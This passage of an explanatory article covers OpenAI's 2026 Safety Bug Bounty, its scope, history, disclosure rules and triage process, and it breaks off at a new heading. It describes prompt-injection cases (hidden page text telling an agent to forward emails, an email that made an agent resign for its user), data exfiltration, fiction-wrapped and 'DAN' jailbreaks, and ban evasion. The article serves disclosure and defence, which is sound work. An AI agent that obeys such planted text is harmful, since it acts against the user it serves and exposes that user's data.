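# OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty: paying outsiders to report AI misuse

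## What OpenAI launched in March 2026

The Safety Bug Bounty is a public program in which OpenAI pays outside researchers who show how someone could misuse its products to cause harm. OpenAI's announcement (2026) is dated March 25, 2026, though some news reports, including one in Infosecurity Magazine, give March 26. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs for other businesses, hosts the program and receives the researchers' submissions.

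A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a company's systems under published rules. OpenAI already had a Security Bug Bounty, which it opened in April 2023, also on Bugcrowd. That program had rewarded 409 findings by the time the second one began, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It covers conventional security vulnerabilities, such as a fault that lets an intruder read a company's database. The new program covers flaws that could do real harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", in OpenAI's words. The two are easy to confuse in news coverage. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes much larger rewards, but those belong to the security program.

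OpenAI invited security researchers and ethical hackers, the usual audience for a bounty, and also safety researchers, who study how an AI model behaves more than how secure the systems around it are. Anyone interested can apply through Bugcrowd.

### How a bug bounty works

A company can't stop outsiders from finding flaws in its products, but it can influence what they do next. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a 2020 order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to other federal agencies, explains why people who find a flaw often keep quiet or go straight to the public. They don't know where to report it, see no sign that anyone will fix it, or fear a lawsuit.

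The basic remedy is a vulnerability disclosure policy, a public page on which an organization names the systems outsiders may test, the methods they may use and the address for reports. The organization also promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules in good faith, which security researchers call safe harbor. None of this requires money, and CISA advised agencies to consider stating outright that they would not pay reporters.

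A bug bounty adds payment for certain kinds of valid findings. Money may attract people who would not otherwise have looked, as CISA notes, but it may also bring more reports and more poor ones, so organizations often hire a platform such as Bugcrowd to help sort them. Organizations may also restrict a bounty to selected researchers, whereas the directive forbids agencies to limit their disclosure policies to people they have vetted. The Safety Bug Bounty is not restricted to selected researchers.

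OpenAI's safety program follows the same rules as its security program, with several additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Under the mid-2024 version of the security program's rules, researchers check which products are in scope and test them using only their own accounts. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report the flaw at once and delete any copies. They submit reports through Bugcrowd and keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team releases them. Staff then triage each report, deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is and who must fix it. OpenAI promises to fix the flaws it confirms, and to credit the first person to report one if the report leads to a change in code or configuration.

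That last condition reflects an assumption behind most bounties, that a flaw is a distinct thing an engineer can repair. The assumption holds well for ordinary software but much less well for an AI model's behavior.

### What the new program covers

OpenAI sorts the flaws it will pay for into three categories:

- Agentic risks including MCP: harm that comes about through agents, which are AI products that act for a user by browsing, sending messages or running code, or through the links between those agents and other services.
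- OpenAI proprietary information: model outputs that reveal company secrets about how its models reason, and flaws that expose other confidential information belonging to the company.
- Account and platform integrity: ways of defeating the controls that OpenAI uses against automated sign-ups, untrustworthy accounts and users it has banned.

OpenAI may also reward a flaw that is not on its list, case by case, if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the company can fix it in discrete steps. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, every report must concern a design or implementation issue in an active OpenAI product that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements."

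### Agents, connectors and MCP

The longest of the three categories covers agents, which can act for the user, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, the company's web browser, views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser much as the user would. If the user has logged in to a bank or an email account, the agent can work there too. Besides Atlas, SecurityWeek lists Codex, which writes and runs software, and Operator, an earlier web-browsing agent, among the products that researchers may test.

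A connector lets ChatGPT read from or act in another service. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, gives email, databases and file storage as examples. Without a connector, a user who wants help with a document has to copy and paste its text into ChatGPT. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, created the standard, and its *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, the plug that fits many makes of device. A developer who builds an MCP interface to a calendar can offer it to any AI application that supports the protocol.

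The same links also create more opportunities for abuse. An email connector lets the agent read text written by strangers and gives it a mailbox to act in. According to Quinn's description of the rules, OpenAI wants reports of MCP flaws that would let an attacker access data without permission or act under someone else's account.

### Prompt injection, exfiltration and jailbreaks

Suppose a user gives an agent access to their email account and asks it to compare hotels. One hotel's web page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading the page to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address, and the agent follows it.

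The planted line is a prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text from a third party as an instruction. Forwarding the messages is data exfiltration, which means sending a user's private data to someone who should not have it. In a jailbreak, the user, rather than a third party, writes a prompt to get the model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. For example, the user might wrap a request for forbidden text in a made-up story and reword it until ChatGPT complies.

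The target differs in each case. Whoever wrote the hotel page is attacking the agent, to take it out of the user's control. The exfiltration harms the user, whose letters a stranger now has. In the jailbreak, the user attacks the safeguards that OpenAI has placed on its own model. If anyone else is harmed, it is later, when the user does something with the text.

Injection and exfiltration often occur together, and OpenAI's announcement puts them in a single item, but either can happen alone. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example of injection alone, in which a landlord hides text in an apartment listing so that an AI assistant recommends the apartment regardless of the user's criteria. The user gets bad advice but loses no data. In its example of both together, a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and one of those emails leads the agent to look for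 bank statements and send them to the attacker. Data can also leak without injection, through an ordinary server fault.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines prompt injection more broadly than OpenAI does. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies jailbreaking as "direct prompt injection", in which the user supplies the malicious text. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls this a misclassification. OpenAI's usage is closer to Willison's, since the company reserves "prompt injection" for attacks by someone who is neither the user nor the AI. The distinction matters to researchers because the Safety Bug Bounty pays for injection and excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in private programs such as the biological-risk bounty that OpenAI (2026) expanded in July.

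### Harm without a security vulnerability

CISA defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, or in its procedures, controls or implementation, that a hostile party could exploit. Attackers typically use vulnerabilities to read or alter data without permission, or to take a service offline.

For example, a server might store each customer's record at a web address ending in a number. The server should check that each request comes from the customer who owns the record. If a programmer forgot to write that check, anyone could read a stranger's record by changing the number. This is a security vulnerability on any definition. The server does something its designers never intended, and an engineer can point to where the check is missing. Once the check is added, the same request fails every time.

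An agent can do comparable damage with every component in working order. In a demonstration that OpenAI published in December 2025, an attacker sent a user an email containing instructions to write a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. Later the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email while doing that job, treated the text as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf. The out-of-office reply never got written. (The exploit was the work of an automated attacker, a model that OpenAI had trained to search for such weaknesses before outsiders found them.)

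The mail system delivered the message to its proper recipient, the agent used powers the user had granted, and nobody stole a password or bypassed an access check. The agent read text and acted on it, as OpenAI had built it to do, but it acted for the wrong person. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts consider such risks "a feature not a bug". That is almost literally true here, because an agent that ignored incoming email would be of little use for answering it.

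OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published two weeks before the bounty launched, compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and who deals all day with people who may be lying. A worker who pays out on a false story has not uncovered a defect in the payment system. The employer expects some deception to succeed and limits the losses, for instance by capping each customer's refunds. OpenAI took a similar approach with the Atlas agent. It trained a new version of the model against the attacks it had found and strengthened the safeguards around it, while conceding that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

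The Bugcrowd rules allow cases like this because they cover "design" issues as well as implementation issues. The forgotten server check is an implementation issue, while an agent that cannot reliably tell its user's wishes from a stranger's has a design weakness. Under the new program, a researcher can report that weakness without first arguing that it is a security vulnerability.

Still, the two kinds of flaw overlap more than the programs' names suggest. Read literally, CISA's definition could cover the agent too, since an attacker can exploit its weakness, and bank statements taken from a mailbox this way are as exposed as any leaked from a server. OpenAI at first kept model behavior out of its security program, but in November 2025 it offered rewards under its existing bounty to researchers who could show a realistic path from a prompt injection to the exposure of user data. The new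 program's clearest addition in this area is therefore the hijacked agent that does harm without leaking anything, as with the resignation letter.

Account abuse raises the same difficulty. The Safety Bug Bounty covers ways to evade a ban, but OpenAI directs reports of users reaching data or features beyond their authorized permissions to the Security Bug Bounty. Quinn nevertheless lists such access among the Safety Bug Bounty's targets. Staff from both programs review reports and can transfer one sent to the wrong program.

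## Why OpenAI first refused such reports

When OpenAI opened its Security Bug Bounty in April 2023, it asked researchers not to use it for reports about how its models behaved. OpenAI (2023) invited reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and offered $200 to $20,000 for each, though it has since raised the maximum. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, gave examples of what researchers could look for: faults in how OpenAI's systems check who a user is and what that user may do, payment problems, and weaknesses in the company's programming interfaces and its own plug-ins. The program did not cover incorrect or malicious content.

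OpenAI said it refused such reports because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted that sentence when the program opened, and the rules still included it in July 2024.

### What the rules excluded

In the 2024 rules, OpenAI printed the exclusion between two warnings in capital letters telling researchers to stop and read it. It ruled out:

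- Jailbreaks and other ways around the model's safeguards, such as "DAN" prompts, in which the user tells ChatGPT to play a character with no restrictions.
- Offensive or dangerous output, such as insults, instructions for doing harm, or malicious code.
- Hallucinations, in which the model only pretends to do something bad, to reveal a secret or to be a computer running code.
- Python code that runs inside ChatGPT's sandbox, a sealed-off environment built for that purpose.

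The last two items mostly concern false alarms. A model asked for a confidential password may make one up, and a researcher may mistake it for a real leak. Someone who believed they had broken out of the sandbox had to attach to their report the output of a standard command that identifies the operating system. OpenAI published the output that would show they were still inside the sandbox.

OpenAI directed reports about model behavior to an online feedback form, so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. It would not accept them through Bugcrowd or pay for them. But it extended safe harbor to people who studied model behavior within the rules, and it might, "in some very limited cases", reward academic research on model safety. Under an exception that became important later, a report about prompts and responses could earn a reward if the problem also had a directly verifiable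 effect on the security of a service in scope.

Sending safety reports elsewhere had drawbacks. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including two at OpenAI: Bugcrowd for vulnerabilities and a content-report form for safety incidents. In their comparison, only the Bugcrowd route made any provision for public disclosure or coordination with other organizations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI's reporting channels existed.

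### The argument for refusing

OpenAI gave its reasoning briefly, adding only that model safety issues often need "substantial research and a broader approach". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A bounty pays for a defect that the company can repair.
2. A model's behavior is statistical. A language model usually picks each word from a range of likely ones, so a prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and many rewordings may work just as well. An engineer has no single faulty line to correct, and no clear way to tell a new flaw from a variant of an old one.
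3. A patch may therefore not exist. More training can make a bad answer rarer without ruling it out.

On this view, a company that paid for jailbreaks would keep paying for reports of the same weakness, just with different wording. OpenAI probably had a practical motive too, though it did not give one. Pringle reported that more than 500 people signed up within about a day of the launch. Almost any of them could have gotten ChatGPT to say something rude, and the minimum reward was $200.

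The weakest step in this reasoning is the assumption that a bounty has to lead to a fix. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) had already suggested in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that a developer might pay for information about a flaw it could not yet fix, because users benefit from knowing a system's limits accurately. Two of the paper's five lead authors worked at OpenAI. The paper also cautioned that flaws in widely used products need more careful handling. That caution applies to ChatGPT, because telling users about a flaw that nobody can fix also tells attackers.

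Model behavior is statistical, but a company can still set a success rate that an attack must reach. In 2026, OpenAI required prompt injections to work at least half the time. A threshold does not solve the problem of duplicates, since two researchers can each reach it with different wordings of the same trick.

OpenAI's account of its defenses partly supports the claim that a patch may not exist. In November 2025 OpenAI called training models to resist prompt injections a "hard, open problem", but it also described automated monitors that look for these attacks and that staff can update quickly to block new ones. A report can therefore lead to a quick, specific change even if the model remains as vulnerable as before. This change is still weaker than an ordinary software patch, because the next attacker can look for wording that the monitor misses.

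The argument was therefore strongest for a product that was little more than a model and a text box. It was a reason to handle the flaws outside a system that pays per bug, but it did not justify ignoring them, and OpenAI did not use it that way.

### Earlier bounties for AI harms

Researchers had been proposing the opposite policy for several years. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) traces the idea of paying outsiders to find bias in AI systems to two articles from 2018. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", because outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them. Their examples for "safety" were claims that a system could explore safely while learning, or could cope with conditions unlike those in its training data, which are quite different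 concerns from hijacked agents.

They also conceded that the analogy with computer security was imperfect. A developer would have to decide how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge submissions, and how to avoid rewarding the wrong kind of work. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) renewed the proposal, on the grounds that much of what the public knew about AI harms came from academics and journalists who had limited access to the systems and often a hostile relationship with the developers.

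Twitter was the first company to try it. Twitter (2021) ran a contest from July 30 to August 6, 2021, on the model it used to crop pictures. The model predicted where a viewer would look first and kept that part of the image. Users had complained in 2020 that it treated people unequally. Entrants received the model and its code, and four judges scored their findings. The five prizes totaled $7,000.

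The winning entry showed that the model favored slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in a group, and that it favored English over Arabic script in memes.

Some of this supports what OpenAI later wrote. Several entrants reported similar harms, so the reports did not form a list of unique bugs. The biases seemed to lie in the model itself, which had learned them from recordings of where people looked. Twitter did not patch the model. It had begun showing photos uncropped that May, before the contest, and was already working toward dropping this kind of cropping altogether. Twitter gained knowledge for its $7,000, much as Brundage and colleagues had suggested, and published the findings for other companies that used the same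 eye-tracking data.

Twitter also kept the contest separate from its security bounty, as OpenAI would do with its feedback form. Twitter would close any bias report sent to the security program as "Not Applicable". The contest format made the separation easy, because contest judges only have to rank the entries they receive, while the staff of a standing bounty must decide whether each report is new, what it is worth and who should act on it.

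The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies and campaigns against harms from AI, examined the contest in a January 2022 report on bug bounties for algorithmic harms. According to Kucenko and colleagues, the group criticized Twitter for paying nothing to the users who had first raised the problem. It also objected that the scoring gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged participants from looking for harms to small groups. Finally, it argued that the contest carried little risk for Twitter, which had already published research on the model's flaws and partly withdrawn the model. *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (Smith, 2022) lists stronger protection for outside researchers and a guarantee of some form of public disclosure among the report's recommendations.

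Twitter never held another public contest of this kind. When Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024, they found five programs, all run by American organizations and built around time-limited contests. One belonged to the US Department of Defense, which offered $24,000 for finding bias in an open-source language model. Another was a private service that Bugcrowd sold to its customers. None of the five offered the public a standing reward for reporting bias. OpenAI's refusal therefore went against the policy papers but was in line with what companies were doing.

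### The White House commitments

OpenAI came under political pressure three months after it opened its security program. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary promises that OpenAI and six other companies made to the US government in July 2023. In the fourth, the companies promised to create bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors".

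A company could keep this promise without paying for any reports of unsafe behavior. One option was to pay for what OpenAI's rules excluded, but a company could choose instead "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", and OpenAI already had a bounty that covered ChatGPT. The promise also applied only to models more powerful overall than any released at the time, so it did not cover OpenAI's GPT-4. A year later, OpenAI's exclusion was still in place.

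### From text to actions

OpenAI's products have changed more than its argument for excluding these reports. In 2023, the exclusion mostly covered text that ChatGPT returned to the person who had asked for it.

By November 2025 OpenAI was describing tools that planned trips, helped buy things and could reach a user's connected apps and logged-in sites. A conversation that had once involved one user and one model now included material from many sources, some of them hostile, and the harm could happen inside OpenAI's product.

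This made model behavior more dangerous, but it also made the problem more suitable for a bounty. A researcher could now demonstrate a specific harm, such as an email sent or a file leaked, rather than only objectionable text. OpenAI could also intervene in more places. It let users start an agent without logging it in to any sites, and it made the agent ask for confirmation before a purchase. On sensitive sites, the agent would stop if the user left the tab. Engineers can add or tighten such controls without first fixing the underlying weakness in the model.

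OpenAI's first public step was its November 2025 offer to pay for prompt injections that could expose user data. This hardly changed the company's principle, because the 2024 rules already made an exception for issues with a directly verifiable security impact, and a leak of private data has one. The company had gone further in private in July 2025, when OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applicants to find a jailbreak that would defeat the ChatGPT agent's safeguards on biology and chemistry.

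### Was there a private version first?

The Safety Bug Bounty may have begun as a private program. heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security* reports that researchers could previously take part only by invitation. Bounties commonly start this way, and OpenAI called the March 2026 program "public", but its announcement mentions no earlier phase.

An invitation-only phase is plausible, but heise online is the only source that reports one, and other evidence is thin. Both heise and Quinn noted that Bugcrowd already showed two rewarded reports shortly after the launch. These might have been left over from a private trial. They might equally have been new, since Bugcrowd listed 14 accepted vulnerabilities within about a day of the security program's opening in 2023, when staff took two hours on average to accept or reject a report. heise may also have been referring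 to OpenAI's private biology bounties.

### The 2026 wording

The new program reversed only part of the old exclusion, as a comparison of the two sets of terms shows.

| Type of report | Security Bug Bounty, July 2024 | Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Out of scope; feedback form | Out of scope; occasional private campaigns |
| Rude or offensive output | Out of scope | Out of scope |
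| Outside text that hijacks an agent | Eligible only with a directly verifiable security impact | Eligible if it reliably causes a harmful action or a leak |
| Output that reveals secrets | Out of scope if the model invents them | Eligible if it reveals proprietary information about reasoning |

For flaws that fit none of its listed categories, OpenAI asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The word "discrete" was also central to the 2023 refusal, but then the flaw itself had to be a discrete bug, whereas now it is enough that the remedy comes in discrete steps. An agent's tendency to treat what it reads as true would fail the old test because it is spread throughout the model. It can pass the new one if, for example, a confirmation screen would have stopped the damage.

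OpenAI does not repeat this condition for the categories it lists, where it has in effect already decided that reports are worth having. In 2023 it turned safety reports away because it had no direct fix for them, and fixability still affects what it pays. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward of $7,500 is for reports that describe severe, consistently reproducible problems and include a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations.

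## How a report is filed, judged and routed

Suppose a researcher suspects that hidden text on a web page can make the agent in ChatGPT Atlas send messages from the user's email account. Before testing this, the researcher has to read OpenAI's program brief, which lists what outsiders may test and what OpenAI will pay for, and Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, which bind everyone who registers on the platform. If the two conflict, the brief takes precedence.

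Bugcrowd's rules and OpenAI's conflict in places. Bugcrowd discourages reports about ways around a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, unless the researcher can show that the bypass is part of a more serious attack. But OpenAI's safety program asks for ways to bypass anti-automation controls. Bugcrowd also rejects findings that depend mainly on social engineering, such as phishing emails that fool an employee. Prompt injection tricks an AI agent in much the same way, and it is first on OpenAI's list of flaws it wants reported.

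### Rules for testing

Researchers may use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorizes otherwise, so the Atlas researcher has to act as both attacker and victim. They put the hostile text on a page they control, then have their own agent, with access to their own mailbox, read it. They should also keep other people's agents away from the page, because OpenAI's July 2024 rules prohibited disrupting systems or harming other users' experience. Bugcrowd also requires anyone who notices a system slowing down during a test to stop all automated tools at once.

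Even a careful test can expose a stranger's data. The researcher must then stop at once and delete every copy. This protects the stranger but limits the evidence, because the researcher can't find out how many people the flaw affects or whether it works a second time.

OpenAI requires researchers to hand over their findings unconditionally. It withdraws safe harbor from anyone who uses threats or extortion to get a response.

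Bugcrowd's *Code of Conduct* bars researchers from using generative AI tools in ways that disclose confidential information, including their own findings. The rule is awkward for this kind of research because testing ChatGPT requires typing the attack into it. ChatGPT at least belongs to OpenAI, which will receive the report, but pasting the draft report into a rival's chatbot to improve the English could be a breach.

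The safety program took its rules of conduct from the security program. Most of the additions that SecurityWeek describes concern what researchers may report, such as ways around abuse protections and flaws in connectors. In its announcement, OpenAI also added one restriction on testing, requiring anyone who tests MCP risks to comply with the terms of service of any third parties involved.

### What safe harbor covers

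OpenAI based its policy on disclose.io, an open-source project that drafts standard legal terms for bounties and disclosure policies. When Bugcrowd adopted the project's wording as the default for its customers' programs, it said the safe harbor text would refer to two American laws. Honest security testing can look like a violation of either the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to a computer without authorization, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the technical locks on copyrighted material, including software.

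The software-hosting company GitHub has published a fuller promise. It treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" conduct under both laws. It waives its copyright claim against researchers who get around technical protections on the products its bounty covers, and it promises not to sue them or alert the police over accidental or good-faith violations. The anti-hacking law depends on whether access was authorized, so permission from the system's owner removes much of the legal risk.

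A company can authorize access only to its own systems. GitHub warns researchers that it cannot bind a third party whose networks or products their work involves, and OpenAI is in the same position. Suppose a researcher connects ChatGPT to another company's calendar service, then plants an invitation containing a malicious instruction. OpenAI can permit the test of ChatGPT, but it can't stop the calendar company from closing the researcher's account or suing for breach of contract. The 2024 rules gave OpenAI's bounty policy precedence over other relevant agreements, which helps if OpenAI's ordinary terms of use forbid what the bounty allows, but the policy can't change the researcher's contract with the calendar company.

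This makes MCP harder to test than the rest of the program. Anyone may implement the standard, so a researcher can avoid the problem by building their own MCP server and filling it with invented appointments. That would show how ChatGPT handles hostile text from a calendar, but it would not reveal a mistake in the real calendar company's integration. To look for one, the researcher would also need that company's permission.

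Safe harbor also has limits within OpenAI's own products. Bugcrowd's *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor* explains that the company should list every system that safe harbor covers, and that testers are not authorized to test anything else. A researcher who follows an attack from a listed product into an unlisted one loses protection at that point, even if the attack leads there naturally.

### Submission and triage

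The Atlas researcher files the report on Bugcrowd's platform. Bugcrowd encourages a video or screenshot of the attack, and forbids researchers to put it on a public site such as YouTube. The report then moves through a series of statuses, which Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* defines roughly as follows:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New | Nobody has reviewed the report |
| Triaged | The report may be valid and needs a second review |
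| Unresolved | The report is valid and the company has yet to fix the flaw |
| Resolved | The report is valid and the company has fixed the flaw |
| Out of Scope | The program does not cover the flaw |
| Not Reproducible | Reviewers could not make the flaw happen from the information given |
| Informational | The company accepts the risk or sees no impact |
| Not Applicable | The report does not apply to the product |

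"Triaged" is used here in a narrow sense, for a report that has passed a first review and awaits a second. One of Bugcrowd's security engineers normally does the first review. OpenAI says that its Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams triage submissions to the new program, so both companies probably handle each report.

Bugcrowd expects triage to take less than seven business days on average in the programs it manages, and encourages companies to reach a final status within 14 days after that. In a policy on cataloging vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. But that policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other flaws in model behavior, so someone reporting a hijacked agent may not be able to rely on it. These times are all goals, while the researcher faces a firmer limit. Bugcrowd's terms allow a report to be closed if the researcher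 doesn't answer a request for information within seven days.

A researcher who thinks a reviewer has made a mistake can dispute it in the submission itself. If the company refuses to fix the flaw and does not reply within 14 days, the researcher can ask Bugcrowd's support staff to mediate, but the company makes the final decision on whether to fix anything.

### Which program takes the report

OpenAI says it can move a report between its programs based on scope or ownership. Scope means which program's rules cover the flaw. The announcement does not define ownership, but software companies usually use the word for the team responsible for a component, which would have to fix it. Choosing the wrong program therefore shouldn't disqualify a report. Where the report ends up still matters to the researcher, and more so since November 2026, when OpenAI raised the rewards in the security program,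 as Pogorelec reported.

The hijacked Atlas agent belongs in the Safety Bug Bounty because an outsider's text has taken control of a user's agent. The report qualifies if the attack is reliable enough and the result harmful enough. If the researcher finds that the messages went out because a server failed to check who was sending them, that would be a conventional security fault, and staff could pass the report to the security team.

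If a junior employee finds a way to open files in the company's ChatGPT workspace that only administrators should see, the employee has exceeded a user's authorized permissions. In its post, OpenAI directs such reports to the Security Bug Bounty, and Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* repeats that instruction. Quinn's article for DIGIT puts such access in the safety program instead, but Quinn was describing the program on Bugcrowd, where the wording may have differed from the post. Quinn could also have easily made a mistake, because OpenAI placed the instruction under the safety program's heading for account and platform integrity. OpenAI's post is the better guide because the company decides where reports go.

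Evading a ban falls under the Safety Bug Bounty. For example, a suspended user might be able to open a new account by slightly changing their sign-up details. This gets around the suspension without bypassing any permission check, because the new account can do only what any customer's account can do.

If ChatGPT merely insults someone, neither program will pay, and a report on Bugcrowd would probably end as "Out of Scope".

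These cases are clear because each contains a single flaw, but a real attack may combine several. For example, an injected instruction might lead an agent to a page exposed by a missing permission check. The safety team could then be responsible for the injection and the security team for the missing check.

### Severity, repair and payment

Once reviewers accept that a flaw is real, they rate it. Bugcrowd's scale runs from P1, for critical flaws, down to P5, for informational findings that earn nothing from OpenAI. Under the 2024 rules, OpenAI took most initial ratings from Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a public list that gives each common type of flaw a default priority. OpenAI could then change a rating based on how likely the attack was and how much damage it would do. Bugcrowd expects customers to adjust its ratings to suit their own priorities. OpenAI promised a detailed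 explanation to any researcher whose report it downgraded.

The default ratings are a poor guide to flaws in agents. In the March 2025 version of the list, Bugcrowd rated prompt injection P1 whether the attack emptied a mailbox or changed a hotel recommendation, so OpenAI's reviewers have to distinguish between such cases themselves.

Under Bugcrowd's standard terms, a researcher earns a reward only if they are the first to tell the company about a previously unknown issue and their report leads to a change in code or configuration. Such a change is easy to verify when a programmer adds a missing line. It is less clear whether training the next model on examples similar to a reported injection meets the requirement, because a new model may not count as a change in code. The researcher can do little to dispute OpenAI's decision, since the company reserves discretion over whether to pay and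 how much.

The first condition depends on how the company identifies duplicates. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* says a company may mark a report as a duplicate of an earlier submission or of a problem it was already tracking elsewhere. In the second case, the company has to provide evidence that Bugcrowd can compare with the report. The duplicate takes on the status of the original. A company may not mark a report as a duplicate if it has already marked the earlier report as resolved.

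That last rule could benefit people who study prompt injection. Suppose OpenAI blocks the Atlas attack by updating a monitor and marks the report "Resolved", but a second researcher gets past the monitor by rewording the hidden text. OpenAI can't dismiss the second report as a duplicate, so it may have to pay again for what is arguably the same weakness. If the first report were still unresolved, OpenAI could treat the reworded attack as a duplicate and pay nothing. The rule therefore discourages a company from declaring a weakness fixed when it has blocked only one way of exploiting it.

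### Permission to publish

Under Bugcrowd's standard terms, every submission remains the company's confidential information even after the researcher is paid, unless the brief provides otherwise. For public programs, Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure, in which the company and the researcher agree on a date and on whether to release a full or limited account. The researcher can publish only after the problem is fixed and the company gives explicit permission in the submission record.

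Under its 2024 security rules, OpenAI aimed to authorize publication within 90 days of receiving a report, but researchers had to keep their findings confidential until it did, even if the 90 days had passed. Its November 2025 vulnerability policy sets no deadline for publication. Under that policy, OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation" in place, and commits to agreeing on a timeline with them afterward. An allowance for mitigation would be essential for reports about agents, because publication might never happen if it had to wait for a complete fix for prompt injection.

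OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other vendors' software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it respects those vendors' disclosure procedures, with some exceptions.

Reports that OpenAI rejects are also confidential. Someone who reports a model's rude answer through Bugcrowd may be paid nothing and still need OpenAI's consent to publish the report. If researchers want to stay free to write about an out-of-scope flaw, Bugcrowd advises them to report it directly to the company.

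### A real leak or an invented one

In one case from 2026, reviewers at first rejected a report that OpenAI later paid for. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, reported to the security program that ChatGPT had displayed a stranger's health information. Bugcrowd's public page for the report lists a priority of P1, a reward of $2,000 and the status "Resolved". The other details, including the initial rejection, come from Uzonyi.

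Uzonyi (2026), in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, describes using ChatGPT normally, without trying to attack it, and receiving detailed information that came from neither Uzonyi's account nor files. A reviewer closed the first report as "Not Reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Staff treated a follow-up as a duplicate. Uzonyi then sent a third report, whose title began "URGENT: CRITICAL DATA BREACH". The reviewers eventually reopened the closed report, explaining that a broader internal review had confirmed an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions".

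The first reviewer faced a problem that is rare in ordinary software. A language model can invent a patient record, with dates and diagnostic codes, that looks just like a genuine one. Repeating the prompt does not show whether the record is real, because a model may invent a similar one every time and a genuine leak may never recur.

Uzonyi suggests two possible causes but tested neither. AI companies often store parts of prompts their servers have already processed, to save computing time, and the servers may have mixed up two users' stored material. Or a search through uploaded files may have failed to exclude other people's files. In the first case, whether the leak recurred could depend on what other users were doing at that moment, which no outsider can recreate.

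The requirement to stop testing and delete the data made proof even harder, because a reporter who complies with it has little to give a reviewer who asks for more evidence. Only people inside OpenAI can compare the text with actual records.

Uzonyi therefore recommends that a reviewer with access to internal logs examine any report of this kind before anyone closes it as not reproducible. Uzonyi would also treat specific, consistent personal details as grounds for that check. Such details are weak evidence of a leak, because models produce them easily, and each false alarm would also send staff searching through private data. Still, wrongly closing a report leaves a stranger's medical file exposed, which seems much worse than a wasted search.

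Bugcrowd's fields show that OpenAI accepted Uzonyi's report, paid for it and considered the flaw fixed, but they don't show that the health information belonged to a real patient. Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data as authentic, but writes in the chronology that OpenAI did not confirm this and acknowledged only output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". The P1 rating adds little support to Uzonyi's account, because the report's title gave prompt injection as the cause, and Bugcrowd rates prompt injection P1 by default. Uzonyi later concluded that no injection had taken place.

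The reward and the repair are better evidence. OpenAI's 2024 security rules excluded hallucinations, and if ChatGPT had made up the output, the engineers would have had nothing specific to fix. ChatGPT most likely had a real fault in how it kept users' data separate, but whether the fault exposed an actual patient's data is unconfirmed.

The mistaken title could also have sent the report to the wrong program. If staff had taken "prompt injection" literally and moved the report to the Safety Bug Bounty, it would have failed the requirement that an injection work at least half the time, because Uzonyi had seen the leak only once.

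## How outside text can hijack an agent and leak data

Unlike the leak Uzonyi reported, a prompt injection uses text that someone wrote for a model to find. OpenAI requires that this text "reliably hijack a victim's agent". To do that, the text must reach the agent, the model must treat it as an instruction to follow, and the agent must have enough access to carry it out.

### How the text reaches the agent

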